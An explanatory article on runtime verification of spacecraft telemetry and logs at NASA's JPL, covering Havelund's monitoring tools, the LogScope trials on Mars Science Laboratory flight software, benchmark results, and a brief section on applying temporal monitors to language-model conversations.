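# Runtime verification of spacecraft telemetry and logs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

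## What runtime verification is and how it came to JPL

In runtime verification, a program reads the record of one execution of a computer system and checks whether that execution obeyed a set of formally written rules. Klaus Havelund and his colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, have applied it to the commands that operators send to spacecraft and to telemetry, the data that spacecraft send back about their state and actions.

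The spacecraft work began because software tests produced more events than an engineer could read. In the late 2000s JPL was testing the flight software of the Mars Science Laboratory (MSL), the mission that landed the rover Curiosity on Mars in 2012. *An Entry Point for Formal Methods* (Barringer, Groce and colleagues, 2010) reports that even a short test produced hundreds of thousands of recorded events. Most had little to do with what was being tested. *From Scripts to Specifications* (Groce, Havelund and Smith) gives the example of commands that fire pyrotechnic devices, where the few commands and responses of interest were mixed in with start-up messages, communications, routine health updates and noise from faulty modules. A team of about ten test engineers had to pick them out on a tight schedule, with short slots on the test hardware, often very late or very early in the day.

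### Events, traces and monitors

An event is one recorded occurrence together with its data. Barringer and colleagues define it as a mapping from names to values, so that a command becomes a small record with fields for its name, its number and so on. A trace is the finite sequence of events from one run, in time order, and a log is a trace that someone has stored. In their notation:

- Event = Name → Value
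- Log = Event* (a sequence of zero or more events)

A specification is a text in a formal language that describes which traces are acceptable. The monitor is the program that reads the events and decides whether the specification holds. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, a primer by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, also distinguishes the specification from the property, which is the set of acceptable traces. Several specifications can describe the same property, and some are much easier to read than others.

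Traditional verification takes a model M of the whole system and a specification S and tries to prove M ⊨ S, "M satisfies S". Because M represents every run the system could produce, the proof has to cover them all. Theorem proving and model checking (a systematic search through a system's possible states) can do this for small systems or simplified models, but they tend not to scale to a system like a rover. Runtime verification takes a single run σ and checks σ ⊨ S, which is far easier.

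Runtime verification checks only the runs that engineers observe. If σ satisfies S, other runs may still violate it, and a fault that appears only under some rare timing of messages can go undetected however many logs pass. A single trace that violates S, however, is enough to refute M ⊨ S, provided that the log is accurate and the specification matches what its author meant. The method therefore depends on engineers to choose tests that expose faults.

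### One command in a log

MSL's ground software stored five kinds of event:

- commands, which operators issue to the spacecraft;
- event reports (EVRs), messages that the flight software emits when it does something notable, such as completing a command;
- state samples, periodic readings of quantities such as a sensor value;
- state changes, which record that a value has altered;
- data products, such as images and instrument data.

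Commands are the system's input and data products are its output, while the other kinds concern what happens inside it. Barringer and colleagues claim that this scheme fits any monitored system, which is plausible but generalises from one mission. They also note that state samples and state changes could count as one kind.

A tutorial from the same group, Barringer, Havelund and colleagues (2009), in *Rule Systems for Runtime Verification*, contains a simplified log of five events in which the spacecraft takes a picture:

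1. Command PIC_4, number 231.
2. Event report: dispatch of PIC_4, number 231.
3. State sample: a data number with the value 5.
4. Event report: success of PIC_4, number 231.
5. Data product: an image of size 1,200.

The number 231 identifies the command that each report refers to. Without it, a monitor could not determine which of two identical picture commands had succeeded. The state sample in the middle is unrelated to the command's progress, so a rule requiring success in the next event after dispatch would wrongly report a failure here. Log rules therefore tend to use "eventually" or "not before", which allow unrelated events in between.

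A safety property requires that something bad never happens. An example is the rule that no event report may show a command failing after an operator has issued it, which a single event can violate. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as every command succeeding. On an endless trace, waiting could never show that this second rule had been violated, because the success report might still come. Logs do end, and by the usual convention an obligation still open at the end of the log counts as a violation.

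The picture log satisfies both rules. If it stopped after the state sample, it would still satisfy the no-failure rule, because it would contain no failure, but it would violate the success rule. Both verdicts are about the log and only indirectly about the spacecraft. A success or a failure might have appeared if recording had continued a little longer, so an engineer who sees an open obligation near the end of a log has to consider whether the test stopped too early.

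Some researchers prefer a monitor that reports this uncertainty. Bartocci and colleagues describe a three-valued logic in which the monitor gives a definite verdict only if every possible continuation of the trace would lead to the same verdict. Under this logic, the monitor can never give a final pass on the no-failure rule or a final fail on the success rule. This more accurately reflects what is known while an execution is still in progress, but it is less useful to a tester who wants a result once the run is over.

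### Checking afterwards or during the run

A monitor can work offline, on a stored log, or online, on events as they occur. Online monitoring is attractive because the system can still react. In *Rule-Based Runtime Verification*, Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues mention steering a program back to safety when it violates a property. Monitoring can also be worthwhile once a system is in service, because some errors will survive every effort to find them before deployment, as Havelund (2022) writes in *Specification-based Monitoring in C++*.

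Offline monitoring happens too late to intervene in a run, but it uses a complete log, which a program can sort by spacecraft time before the monitor processes it. This mattered a good deal for MSL because messages from the spacecraft have different priorities and do not reach the ground in the order the flight software produced them. The test team had tried to check events during the run, but delayed and reordered telemetry made this unreliable.

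Much the same algorithm can serve for both online and offline monitoring. The main difference is the form of the verdict. An offline tool can simply report pass or fail. RuleR, one of the group's earlier tools, can return "still true" when nothing has gone wrong so far but rules remain active, and "still false" when an expected event has yet to arrive.

### From Java programs to rule systems

Havelund had been working on these ideas for years before he applied them to spacecraft logs. According to his JPL staff page, he received his doctorate from the University of Copenhagen in 1994 and was a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center in California from 1997 to 2005. During that period, runtime verification was becoming its own field, centered on a workshop that began in 2001.

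At Ames, he and Grigore Rosu of the University of Illinois built Java PathExplorer, a tool that monitors Java programs. *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer* (Havelund and Rosu, 2002) describes how the tool inserts extra instructions into a compiled program. As the program runs, these instructions send events to a separate observer, which checks them against formulas in temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The observer can also look for signs of deadlock, a state in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. It needs no specification to do this, and it can use one run to warn of deadlocks that might occur in other runs, though some warnings may be false alarms.

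In a case study on 35,000 lines of C++ code for a rover controller, the approach found a deadlock with little effort. This was encouraging, but the deadlock analysis most likely found it, so the case study provides little evidence about how well hand-written temporal rules find faults.

Eagle followed in 2004. By then researchers had proposed a whole range of logics for monitoring, and Howard Barringer of the University of Manchester, with Havelund, Allen Goldberg and Koushik Sen, wanted one small language in which users could define the others. Their solution was recursion:

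- Always(F) = F and, in the next state, Always(F)
- Eventually(F) = F or, in the next state, Eventually(F)

The rule for commands is then Always(command → Eventually(success)). When a command arrives, the monitor rewrites this formula as the conditions the rest of the trace must meet, which are Eventually(success) and the original Always rule. If a success arrives, Eventually(success) becomes true and drops out. If the trace ends first, Eagle evaluates every leftover "always" as true and every leftover "eventually" as false, so the monitor reports a violation. Each operator's definition thus includes its value at the end of a log. The monitor never has to store the trace, because the rewritten formula contains all the information needed.

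All that rewriting could take a lot of computation. Barringer, Rydeheard and Havelund (2007), in *Rule systems for run-time monitoring*, report that real-world use had exposed inefficiencies, above all in manipulating formulas on a large scale. The 2009 tutorial describes another difficulty. Eagle has an operator that splits a trace into two parts, and a careless specification leaves the split point open, which sometimes produces a wrong answer. Barringer and colleagues also concede there that the rewriting may be inefficient only because they had not found a good implementation.

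They built a simpler system, RuleR, instead of repairing Eagle. A RuleR specification is a collection of named rules, some of which are active at any moment. At each step, the monitor applies the active rules to the next observations to determine which rules will be active at the following step. If a rule permits several outcomes, the monitor tracks them all in parallel, so it never has to go back over the trace. It reports failure when none of them is consistent with the observations.

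The tutorial illustrates this with a check that a program closes only files it has opened:

1. The program opens file 1. The monitor activates a rule, Track(file 1), that remembers the open file.
2. The program opens file 2 and closes file 1. Track(file 2) becomes active and Track(file 1) lapses.
3. The program closes file 3. No Track rule for that file is active, so the monitor prints an error.

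Track(file 2) is still active at the end. If the specification forbids any Track rule from remaining active when the trace ends, the monitor reports that too. The active rules are the monitor's memory. Each can carry data (here the identity of a file), so one rule is enough for any number of files or, on a spacecraft, commands.

### The case for the logs that already exist

Havelund moved to JPL in 2006 to join its Laboratory for Reliable Software, a research group on automated software verification. The group was new when Gerard Holzmann, a leader in that field, joined it (JPL, 2003). In 2008 the MSL test team asked the laboratory for help with test automation. Groce had been a member of the laboratory before he left for Oregon State University. Margaret Smith worked in JPL's software system engineering group, and Barringer contributed from Manchester. The 2010 paper also acknowledges Rajeev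 Joshi, another JPL researcher. *Formal Methods Efforts at JPL* (Havelund, 2017) shows that Joshi was still working with Havelund years later, on models of software written in the programming language Scala. Havelund is still at JPL, according to *Committees* (RV 2026), which lists the organisers and reviewers of the field's annual conference.

Java PathExplorer depended on instrumentation, which is extra code that makes a program emit events. The testers at MSL could not ask the flight software's programmers to accept such code. The software had more than three million lines and about 160 threads, and its thirty or so programmers had little time for anything except writing it.

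Instrumentation also slows a program down. In one experiment with RuleR, a Java loop over a list of 50,000 numbers took about 0.75 seconds by itself and 5.37 seconds with online monitoring. The inserted code alone doubled the running time. The loop did very little work between events, so the ratio is close to a worst case. But memory and processor time are scarce on an embedded computer, so even a much smaller overhead would be unwelcome.

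MSL's software did produce detailed logs, because operators need them to command the spacecraft and understand what it does. This led to the group's central argument in 2010, that runtime verification should start from logs because critical systems already produce them. In *Formal analysis of log files*, Barringer, Groce and colleagues argue that the system's design already accounts for the overhead of logging, and that checking the log afterwards does not increase it.

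This argument seems hard to fault as far as the flight computer is concerned, but a monitor can check only what the programmers decided to log. If no event records that a heater has switched on, the monitor cannot check specifications that depend on it. The group therefore also recommended that engineers write each requirement as a condition on sequences of events, and that the software log at least those events. Where this requires new log statements, some of the burden of instrumentation returns, though as a planned part of development rather than an intrusion by testers. Barringer and colleagues admitted that these ideas might prompt a "yes of course", but replied that, given current practice in software projects, they might be rather ground-breaking.

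LogScope, their tool for MSL, had its own specification language for writing the rules. They thought this language was better than ordinary scripts, but left open whether a well-designed Python library would have brought the same benefits. Havelund and his colleagues later tried the library approach in Scala, with TraceContract and LogFire.

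## How TraceContract and LogFire check a log

TraceContract adopted Eagle's idea of rewriting a formula at every event. In *TRACECONTRACT* (2011), Barringer and Havelund present it as a Scala library, so a specification is itself Scala code and can mix temporal rules with ordinary programming. LogFire, which Havelund published two years later, is also a Scala library, but it works more like RuleR, with rules that act on stored facts.

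### Rewriting formulas in TraceContract

A TraceContract monitor holds a collection of formulas. When an event e arrives, the monitor applies each formula f to it and replaces f with the result, f(e). The result may be True, False, f itself (if the event is irrelevant) or a new formula that the rest of the log has to satisfy. The monitor then simplifies the result by the usual laws of logic:

- True and f becomes f
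- False and f becomes False
- f and f becomes f

Without this step, the formula would grow throughout the run, because every obligation already met would stay in it as "True".

Most specifications consist of formulas that Barringer and Havelund call states. A state contains a list of cases, each of which pairs a pattern for an event with the formula that should follow. The main kinds of state differ as follows:

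| Kind | If no case matches the event | If a case matches | At the end of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | stays active | stays active and adds the new formula | true |
| state | stays active | gives way to the new formula | true |
| hot | stays active | gives way to the new formula | false |

The "state" and "hot" kinds differ only in their value at the end of the log, so a user writes safety properties with "state" and liveness properties with "hot". TraceContract also has stricter kinds of state, such as "weak", which becomes False if the next event matches none of its cases. This suits a protocol that permits only certain events at each point.

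### Two errors in four events

Barringer, Havelund and colleagues, in *Checking Flight Rules with TRACECONTRACT*, use a very short log to demonstrate both kinds of violation. They check it against two rules:

- Success rule: every command must eventually succeed, and must not fail before it does.
- No-repeat rule: a command must not succeed twice unless an operator has issued a command of the same name in between.

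In a slightly simplified notation, where "error" means False and "ok" means True, the rules are:

- always { COMMAND(x) → hot { FAIL(x) → error, SUCCESS(x) → ok } }
- always { SUCCESS(x) → state { SUCCESS(x) → error, COMMAND(x) → ok } }

The outer event sets the value of x, and the inner cases match only events with that value. The table shows what remains of each rule after each event. "Always" stands for the original rule, and Hot(x) and State(x) stand for the inner states.

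| Event | Success rule | No-repeat rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. COMMAND(STOP_DRIVING) | Always and Hot(STOP_DRIVING) | Always |
| 2. COMMAND(TAKE_PICTURE) | Always and Hot(STOP_DRIVING) and Hot(TAKE_PICTURE) | Always |
| 3. SUCCESS(STOP_DRIVING) | Always and Hot(TAKE_PICTURE) | Always and State(STOP_DRIVING) |
| 4. SUCCESS(STOP_DRIVING) | Always and Hot(TAKE_PICTURE) | False |
| End of log | False | (error already reported) |

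At event 3, Hot(STOP_DRIVING) becomes True and the simplification removes it. The same event activates State(STOP_DRIVING) under the no-repeat rule. Event 4 then matches that state's error case, which evaluates to False. Since "False and f" is False for any f, no later event can satisfy the rule, and the monitor can report the violation immediately.

The picture command could still succeed after event 4, so the monitor reports nothing about it until the program signals the end of the log. The monitor then evaluates "always" as true and "hot" as false, so their conjunction is false.

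TraceContract prints a safety error with events 3 and 4, and a liveness error with event 2 and a note that an event is missing. It leaves out events that had no effect on the formula by starting a separate property for each new obligation under an "always" rule and recording only the events that change that property. The original rule remains in force, so the monitor keeps checking other commands after an error about STOP_DRIVING. A two-line explanation is probably very useful to a tester working with a log of hundreds of thousands of events.

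The example identifies commands only by name, so one success would satisfy the obligations of two TAKE_PICTURE commands. In the 2011 paper, Barringer and Havelund avoid this with command numbers, like the 231 in the earlier picture log.

Deadlines can also produce late verdicts. Barringer and colleagues formalise a rule that a spacecraft must point at the sun within 30 minutes of the command. They use a hot state whose only exit is a status report that arrives in time. If the report arrives 31 minutes after the command, no case matches it, the state stays active and the error appears only at the end of the log. The delay hardly matters for a stored log. Someone monitoring live telemetry would want another case that turns a late report into an immediate error, but even that case could not trigger until a report arrived.

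Barringer and Havelund claim that TraceContract can encode any property in temporal logic. They rely on a theorem that any formula of linear temporal logic, the standard version for single traces, can be split into parts about the past, the present and the future. TraceContract handles the future with state formulas and the past with a small database of facts that a rule can add, delete and look up. The argument adapts a translation they had already published for RuleR, and they left a full formal semantics of TraceContract for later. The claim may matter less in practice than it appears to, because a specification can contain any Scala code, including tests that temporal logic cannot express. This freedom also means that TraceContract cannot easily analyse its own specifications, which makes them hard to optimise.

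### Facts and rules in LogFire

LogFire makes the database of facts the center of the method. A rule has conditions on the left, which can refer to the current event and to facts in memory, and actions on the right, such as adding or deleting a fact. The success and no-repeat rules could look like this:

- On COMMAND(x): add Pending(x), and delete Succeeded(x) if it is in memory.
- On SUCCESS(x), with Pending(x) in memory: delete Pending(x).
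- On FAIL(x), with Pending(x) in memory: report an error.
- On SUCCESS(x), with Succeeded(x) in memory: report an error.
- On SUCCESS(x): add Succeeded(x).

After the two commands, memory contains Pending(STOP_DRIVING) and Pending(TAKE_PICTURE). At event 3, the monitor replaces Pending(STOP_DRIVING) with Succeeded(STOP_DRIVING). At event 4, it finds Succeeded(STOP_DRIVING) in memory and reports an error. Pending(TAKE_PICTURE) is still in memory when the log ends, and a final check for leftover Pending facts reports that too. TraceContract gives the same verdicts, but it uses active states instead of facts.

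LogFire runs such rules with Rete, an algorithm that Charles Forgy published in 1982 for rule-based systems in artificial intelligence. LogFire uses it instead of the simplest method, which is to compare every rule with every combination of facts after each event. That method would mostly repeat earlier comparisons, because a single event changes very little in memory.

Rete turns the conditions of all the rules into a network. Each node stores the facts, or combinations of facts, that satisfy the conditions up to that point. Once Pending(TAKE_PICTURE) is in memory, the network stores it as a partial match for the rule that deletes it, with only a success event missing. When an event arrives, Rete checks whether it completes any stored partial matches instead of evaluating the rules from scratch. Storing and updating these matches takes time and memory, so Rete helps mainly when there are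 many facts.

In ordinary Rete, a fact remains in memory until a rule removes it. At event 3, the success of STOP_DRIVING adds the fact Succeeded(STOP_DRIVING). If the event also stayed in memory, it would match the fact it had just created, and the monitor would report a second success after seeing only one. California Institute of Technology's *LogFire*, the code's public description, describes a modified Rete algorithm that avoids this by treating events as a special kind of fact with a short lifespan. The monitor must store anything it needs to remember about an event in an ordinary fact.

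Rules of this kind are longer than the equivalent temporal formulas. JPL concedes this in Tech Briefs' *LogFire* (2021), a magazine notice about the software, but describes the rules as natural to write, much like a program. This is the view of the tool's developers, and a trial with other users would be needed to confirm it.

### The benchmark against six other systems

Havelund tested LogFire against six other systems. Three came from his own group: RuleR, LogScope and TraceContract. The others were Drools, a rule engine for business software; Rete/UL, a variant of Rete that disconnects parts of the network while they have nothing to match; and Mop, a runtime verification framework from the University of Illinois. *Monitoring with Data Automata* (2014) gives results for seven logs, along with figures for Havelund's newer tool, Daut. The speeds below are in events per millisecond, so higher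 is better.

| Log | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events (thousands, rounded) | 31 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,001 | 1,010 |
| "Memory" | 1 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Mop | 595 | 1,381 | 1,559 | 1,341 | 7,143 | 7,096 | 847 |
| LogFire | 26 | 42 | 41 | 34 | 23 | 8 | 1 |
| Rete/UL | 38 | 109 | 75 | 41 | 14 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Drools | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
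| RuleR | 95 | 138 | 78 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.034 | did not finish |
| TraceContract | 48 | 69 | 37 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.036 | did not finish |
| LogScope | 17 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Daut | 49 | 84 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 86 | 80 |

"Memory" is most likely the number of obligations open at the same time, such as commands that have not yet succeeded. The exact lengths of the logs fit this reading. Log 4, for instance, has a memory of 30 and contains 2,000,060 events, and the extra 60 would allow one event to open each obligation and one to close it.

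Mop was faster than LogFire and the other five on every log. LogFire was slower than TraceContract on logs 1 and 2, where there was little to remember, but slowed down much less as the amount to remember grew. On log 6 it took about four minutes, while TraceContract took over 15 hours. Drools was slow at first but overtook LogFire on log 7. The developers of Mop and Drools helped Havelund use their systems, and he published figures in which his own tool lost, so there is little reason to suspect that he biased the comparison. Mop's speed varies oddly from log to log, but none of its runs lasted more than 1.5 seconds, so start-up effects could account for some of the variation.

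TraceContract slows down partly because its monitor is designed to apply every active formula to every event, though most of those formulas concern some other command. But between logs 5 and 6 the memory grew fivefold and the running time about 25-fold, so other operations in the implementation must also have taken longer as the number of formulas grew.

Mop avoids the search by dividing the trace according to its data. All events about STOP_DRIVING go to one small monitor and all events about TAKE_PICTURE to another. An index maps each data value to its monitor, so the number of other open commands hardly affects the time needed to find the right one. This design limits what a specification can express, because each monitor works with the names of events and cannot compare their data with data elsewhere in the trace. For example, Barringer and Havelund's 2011 paper includes the requirement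 that consecutive command numbers increase by exactly one. Mop would send commands 7 and 8 to different monitors, and neither monitor could compare the two numbers. In TraceContract, the requirement is a one-line comparison in Scala.

Daut's states carry data, as TraceContract's do, but its specifications are written in a separate small language that the tool can analyse. Daut can therefore build an index from an event's name and values to the states waiting for that event. Its speed barely changed between a memory of 1 and a memory of 5,000. Havelund also timed a version that follows the language's formal semantics directly, apparently without the index. That version took 92 minutes on log 7, while Daut took 13 seconds. On logs 1 and 2 it was about twice as fast as Daut, so the index slows checking when there is little to look up.

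These differences are smaller for someone waiting for a verdict on a stored log, because the monitoring times exclude reading and parsing, which took 46 seconds for log 6. With parsing added, Mop needed about 46 seconds and Daut about 69, although Mop's monitoring alone was some 80 times faster. On log 1, parsing took three seconds and no system needed much more than that to check the events. Monitoring time would have been a real obstacle only with the tools that took hours on logs with hundreds of obligations open at once.

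The benchmark cannot show whether a mission's logs are like that. The table also does not identify the property that the monitors checked, and a rule with more conditions might change the ranking. Running times do not measure whether engineers can write the rules correctly, or whether the rules catch faults that an engineer would otherwise have missed. Those questions probably matter more for a mission than another tenfold increase in speed.

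### DejaVu and conversations with language models

Havelund later worked on DejaVu with Doron Peled of Bar-Ilan University and Dogan Ulus. DejaVu uses first-order past-time temporal logic. "First-order" means that a formula can say "for every x" or "there is an x", and "past-time" means that it refers only to the present and earlier events. One rule missing from the four-event example is easy to write in this logic:

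- For every x: if SUCCESS(x) occurs now, then COMMAND(x) occurred at some earlier point.

The success rule and the no-repeat rule both allow a success report for a command that nobody issued, so a new rule forbids it. To check this rule, DejaVu keeps the set of values of x for which "COMMAND(x) occurred" is true, and adds to it whenever a command arrives. After event 2 the set is {STOP_DRIVING, TAKE_PICTURE}, so both success reports for STOP_DRIVING pass. A success report for a command outside the set would violate the rule immediately.

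DejaVu stores such sets as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one bit at a time and share identical parts. It first gives each data value a binary number. If STOP_DRIVING is 00 and TAKE_PICTURE is 01, the set containing both is all the two-bit numbers whose first bit is 0, so the diagram needs only one test. Logical operations such as "and" and "there is an x" work on whole sets at once. A set of thousands of values can have a very small diagram if the numbers follow a pattern, but an irregular set may need a large one.

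The logic can refer only to past events, so it suits safety properties. To check that every command succeeds, a user would have to add an end-of-log event and require that no command is still open when it occurs.

Researchers have begun to apply this kind of monitoring to language models. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) cites DejaVu among earlier work, and the programme of RV 2026 includes DejaVuGuard, by Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled, which monitors conversations with language models. A conversation is a sequence in time, so the temporal part of the check can stay much the same as for spacecraft. The events are harder to obtain, because a spacecraft log already contains records such as SUCCESS(STOP_DRIVING), while a message is free text and a program has to identify the events in it.

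TemporalGuard, a separate tool with the same aim, translates each message into a set of true-or-false statements and checks the resulting trace against safety rules written in past-time logic. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes this approach as readily deployable but notes that this kind of logic has no arithmetic. The logic can express that an alarm must follow within a fixed number of steps, but a limit on the rate of false alarms needs a more expressive language.

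Language models can also help write the monitors. With the tool in *The Power of Reframing Using LLMs in Synthesizing RV Monitors* (2026), a user describes a new temporal operator in ordinary English. The model rewords the description in several ways and generates code for each version, and the tool searches for traces on which the versions give different results. The user then chooses the intended meaning from explanations of the differences. This addresses mistakes in the specification, but even with a correct specification, a monitor can give the wrong verdict if a program misreads a message and records the wrong event.

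## Trials in the testing of flight software

LogScope was the third attempt to automate checks of MSL's test results. The testers had started with Python scripts. The developers of their testing tools then built a system for tracking expected events, but hardly anyone used it properly.

### Scripts that judged a test as it ran

A script sent commands to the "spacecraft", which was either a workstation simulation or real flight hardware, and looked for the right responses as telemetry arrived. Groce and colleagues give the example of DRILL_DMP, a command that makes the flight software send down a file about the drill. The script went roughly like this:

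1. Read several counters, including one for dispatch failures and one for validation failures.
2. Send the command and wait for the standard reports of dispatch and success.
3. Pause until the engineer, who is watching the telemetry on a screen, presses Enter.
4. Wait up to 60 seconds for each of two readings to reach its expected value.
5. Read the failure counters again, and fail the test if either has gone up.
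6. Wait for the drill file.

This was slow and could give the wrong answer. In step 5, the script took the latest value that had reached the ground, however old it was. If a failure counter had gone up on board but the new value had not yet arrived, the script would read the old one and miss the failure.

The second attempt was a registry of expected and prohibited events. A script could now send a command, register what should or should not follow, and move on to the next command while the tool checked the registry in the background. Tests ran much faster. The developers expected bug reports and requests for help, but very few came.

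They discovered why by writing a program that listed every call the test scripts made to their tools. No script used more than half of the registry's functions, and only three functions had more than two calls across all the scripts. Engineers used only the simplest functions and left out all the optional settings, such as timeouts. In the more complicated tests, they waited for the run to finish and then analysed the telemetry with their own code.

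The engineers described the other problems in conversation. The registry could not handle telemetry that arrived out of order. Timeouts were hard to set because delays changed with each software release. The simulation could also run six times faster than real time, so it was unclear which clock a timeout referred to. Adding the checks sometimes doubled the length of a script, and several scripts often tested the same requirement in slightly different ways. Even the registry's developer found the registry difficult to use.

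The count of function calls is good evidence for checking logs after a run, because it reflects what engineers did rather than what they said in meetings, where nobody had complained much. It is weaker evidence for using a formal specification language, since the engineers' homemade Python code also checked logs after the run.

### Rebuilding the timeline

With LogScope, a test script only sends commands. A separate program, LogMaker, builds the log afterwards from the database of MSL's ground software, and LogScope checks that log against a specification. LogMaker sorts events by when they happened on the spacecraft.

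Commands are sent from the ground and carry only the time of their transmission. LogMaker therefore looks for the event report that shows the spacecraft dispatching each command, and uses the time of dispatch as the command's time, so that all times in the log come from the same clock. Groce and colleagues do not explain where LogMaker places a command that the spacecraft never dispatches, although a missing dispatch is one of the faults that a specification should catch.

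Some spacecraft timestamps were also misleading. The flight software could read a series of state values in one pass and stamp them all with the time the pass began. If a command changed a value during the pass, the log could show the effect before the command. A rule that required the change to follow the command would then fail even though the software had worked correctly. Such cases were very rare, but they confused testers and developers. Using LogScope made the flight software team more aware of these ambiguities.

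LogMaker contains all the details specific to MSL. LogScope needs only an ordered list of records with named fields, so another project could in principle reuse LogScope and write its own version of LogMaker.

### A language based on a tester's sketch

LogScope's specification language started as a sketch by a test engineer. The sketch listed events and marked each one "positive" if it had to follow DRILL_DMP or "negative" if it must not. The researchers kept this basic form and added brackets to specify order. Events in square brackets must occur in sequence, while the log can meet requirements in curly brackets in any order.

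A typical rule is that the spacecraft must dispatch each command and then complete it exactly once, with no failure in between. Simplified and combined from two published patterns, the rule is:

- COMMAND(x, y) ⇒ [ DISPATCH(x, y), not FAILURE(x, y), SUCCESS(x, y), not SUCCESS(x, y) ]

Here x is the command's name and y is its number. A "not" between two events covers the stretch of the log between them, and a "not" at the end covers everything that follows. In temporal logic, the same rule would be roughly:

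- Always( COMMAND(x, y) → Eventually( DISPATCH(x, y) and ( not FAILURE(x, y) Until ( SUCCESS(x, y) and Next( Always( not SUCCESS(x, y) ) ) ) ) ) )

"Next" means "from the next event". An engineer reading this formula has to work out which part each operator applies to, whereas the pattern lists the events in order. The researchers left "always", "eventually" and "until" out of the pattern language because they did not think engineers would find them easy to use.

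One of the group's published logs contains a command called RUN_COMMAND, number 18, that fails validation. The rule matches a command's number as well as its name, so the success of another RUN_COMMAND does not count as a success for number 18.

After trying the first version, engineers asked for ways to limit a rule's scope, for instance to the events before the next command, and to test whether a piece of text contained a certain string. The researchers met the second request by letting a rule call any Python function. LogScope could also draw each pattern as a state diagram, which helped test engineers see exactly what they had written.

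An illustrative log for DRILL_DMP contains six events:

| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Command DRILL_DMP, number 1 |
| 2 | Event report: dispatch of DRILL_DMP, number 1 |
| 3 | CMD-0004 changes from 41 to 42 |
| 4 | CMD-0009 changes from 100 to 101 |
| 5 | Data product: DrillAll |
| 6 | Event report: success of DRILL_DMP, number 1 |

The log satisfies the general command rule, with one dispatch followed by one success. But DRILL_DMP also has its own rule. CMD-0004 must change to the command's operation code, then CMD-0007 must increase by one, and then the drill file must arrive. The two failure counters, CMD-0001 and CMD-0009, must not change.

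LogScope finds two violations of this rule. CMD-0009, which counts validation failures, increased at event 4, and CMD-0007 never changed. For the first violation, LogScope prints only events 1 and 4. A tester who relied on the success report alone would have passed this run.

### Faults in the command and power software

MSL's software managers requested the first trial. Members of Havelund's laboratory tried to reproduce the results of an older, hand-coded check on a test that sent commands in random groups of 400. Their more thorough version of the command rule exposed a previously unknown fault in which the flight software produced duplicate success reports.

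The older methods could have missed this. Some engineers had been working around the ordering problem by counting the expected responses at the end of a test, so a duplicate success for one command could make up for a missing success for another.

A test engineer started the next major application of LogScope, on the module that manages the spacecraft's power. The engineer's checks during the run had been unreliable, so he or she replaced them with code that generated hundreds of LogScope specifications, one for each behavior under test. One power-module log had over 11,000 events and 107 commands. The new checks revealed several faults in the power and command modules and more of the timing problems in telemetry.

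Engineers responsible for two other systems also replaced hand-written checks with LogScope specifications. One system verified files sent to the spacecraft, and the other fired its pyrotechnic devices. The group reported that engineers wrote properties in under an hour.

LogScope helped testers find real faults in flight software, but Groce and colleagues do not show whether it found more than the old scripts would have. They do not count the faults that each method found, and no control group tested the same software without LogScope. The researchers found the duplicate reports because they wrote a stricter rule, and a Python script that applied the same rule to the same sorted log would presumably have found them too. An experiment could separate the effect of LogScope's language from the effect of the log by giving two groups of testers LogMaker's output and letting only one group use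 LogScope.

LogScope's own developers wrote the evaluation, but there are some signs that other people at JPL approved of the tool. Groce and colleagues mention that LogScope won a Mariner Award, a JPL prize, for making work on MSL's flight software more productive and the software better, and that people at JPL had discussed using it on other missions. The testers had largely ignored the registry, but several chose to rewrite their checks for LogScope, which is probably better evidence than the award. Even so, the move to checking logs after a run was only partial when the study appeared in May 2010, more than a year before launch.

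### Learning a specification from good runs

The general command rule covers every command, but rules like the one for DRILL_DMP take time to write. Barringer and colleagues report that they noticed this burden through early use of LogScope. They responded with a tool that learns a specification from logs.

An engineer runs a test one or more times and decides whether the runs were good. The engineer chooses which fields LogScope should compare, usually leaving out exact times because they change from run to run. LogScope's learner records every sequence of events in the runs it is given. The engineer can edit the resulting specification before approving it, and LogScope then reports any later run that differs from it. Barringer and colleagues describe the learner as essentially a "diff" tool for logs, like the programs that list the differences between two text files. The engineers who tested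 the pyrotechnic system helped to design the learner and then used it.

The learner can treat a fault as correct behavior. If an engineer had approved a run containing duplicate success reports before anyone knew they were a fault, the learned specification would include both reports. Later runs with the fault would then pass, and the first run of the repaired software would fail. The engineer could prevent this by correcting the specification, but only after noticing the duplicate in a log that might be too long to read.

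A specification of this kind can also be too strict. If two unrelated events swap places, the run no longer matches any recorded sequence, and LogScope reports a difference even though nothing is wrong. The group hoped to learn which events follow a given command in every context, which should reduce these false alarms but would not help detect a fault that was present in every training run. Learned specifications therefore seem best suited to detecting changes between software releases, with an engineer deciding whether each change is an error.

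### Who should write the specifications

Havelund distinguishes two kinds of specification language in *Program your own RV system*. An external language, such as LogScope's, stands alone and has its own parser, the program that reads it. An internal language is essentially a library in an existing programming language, as TraceContract is in Scala.

An external language has the advantage of being small. Engineers have only a few constructs to learn, and a tool can analyse the specification before any log arrives, which can catch simple mistakes. For example, if someone misspells the name of a prohibited event, the rule will never find a violation and will seem to pass. A later version of LogScope lets users declare the event names in advance so that it can detect such misspellings.

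With an internal language, the author can use everything in the host language, including arithmetic, text processing and existing libraries. An internal language is also easier to extend, because a new feature can be an ordinary function, but the author needs to know how to program.

The MSL trial is often hard to interpret as evidence for or against an external language. The testers' sketch led to an external language, and they seem to have learned it quickly. But they already wrote Python every day, so the trial provides no evidence about engineers who do not program. One of their first requests also led the researchers to allow Python inside the rules. The power-module engineer wrote a program to produce specifications instead of writing them all by hand. This favored the external language in one respect, because its specifications were plain text that a program could easily generate.

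Havelund returned to the external approach in 2022 with a new LogScope for monitoring programs written in C and C++, including while they run. The tool translates a specification into a C++ data structure, which a monitoring engine, also written in C++, reads as each event arrives. Specifications consist of states much like TraceContract's. A rule can also refer to the monitor's active states, for instance to report an error if a command succeeds when no state is waiting for its success.

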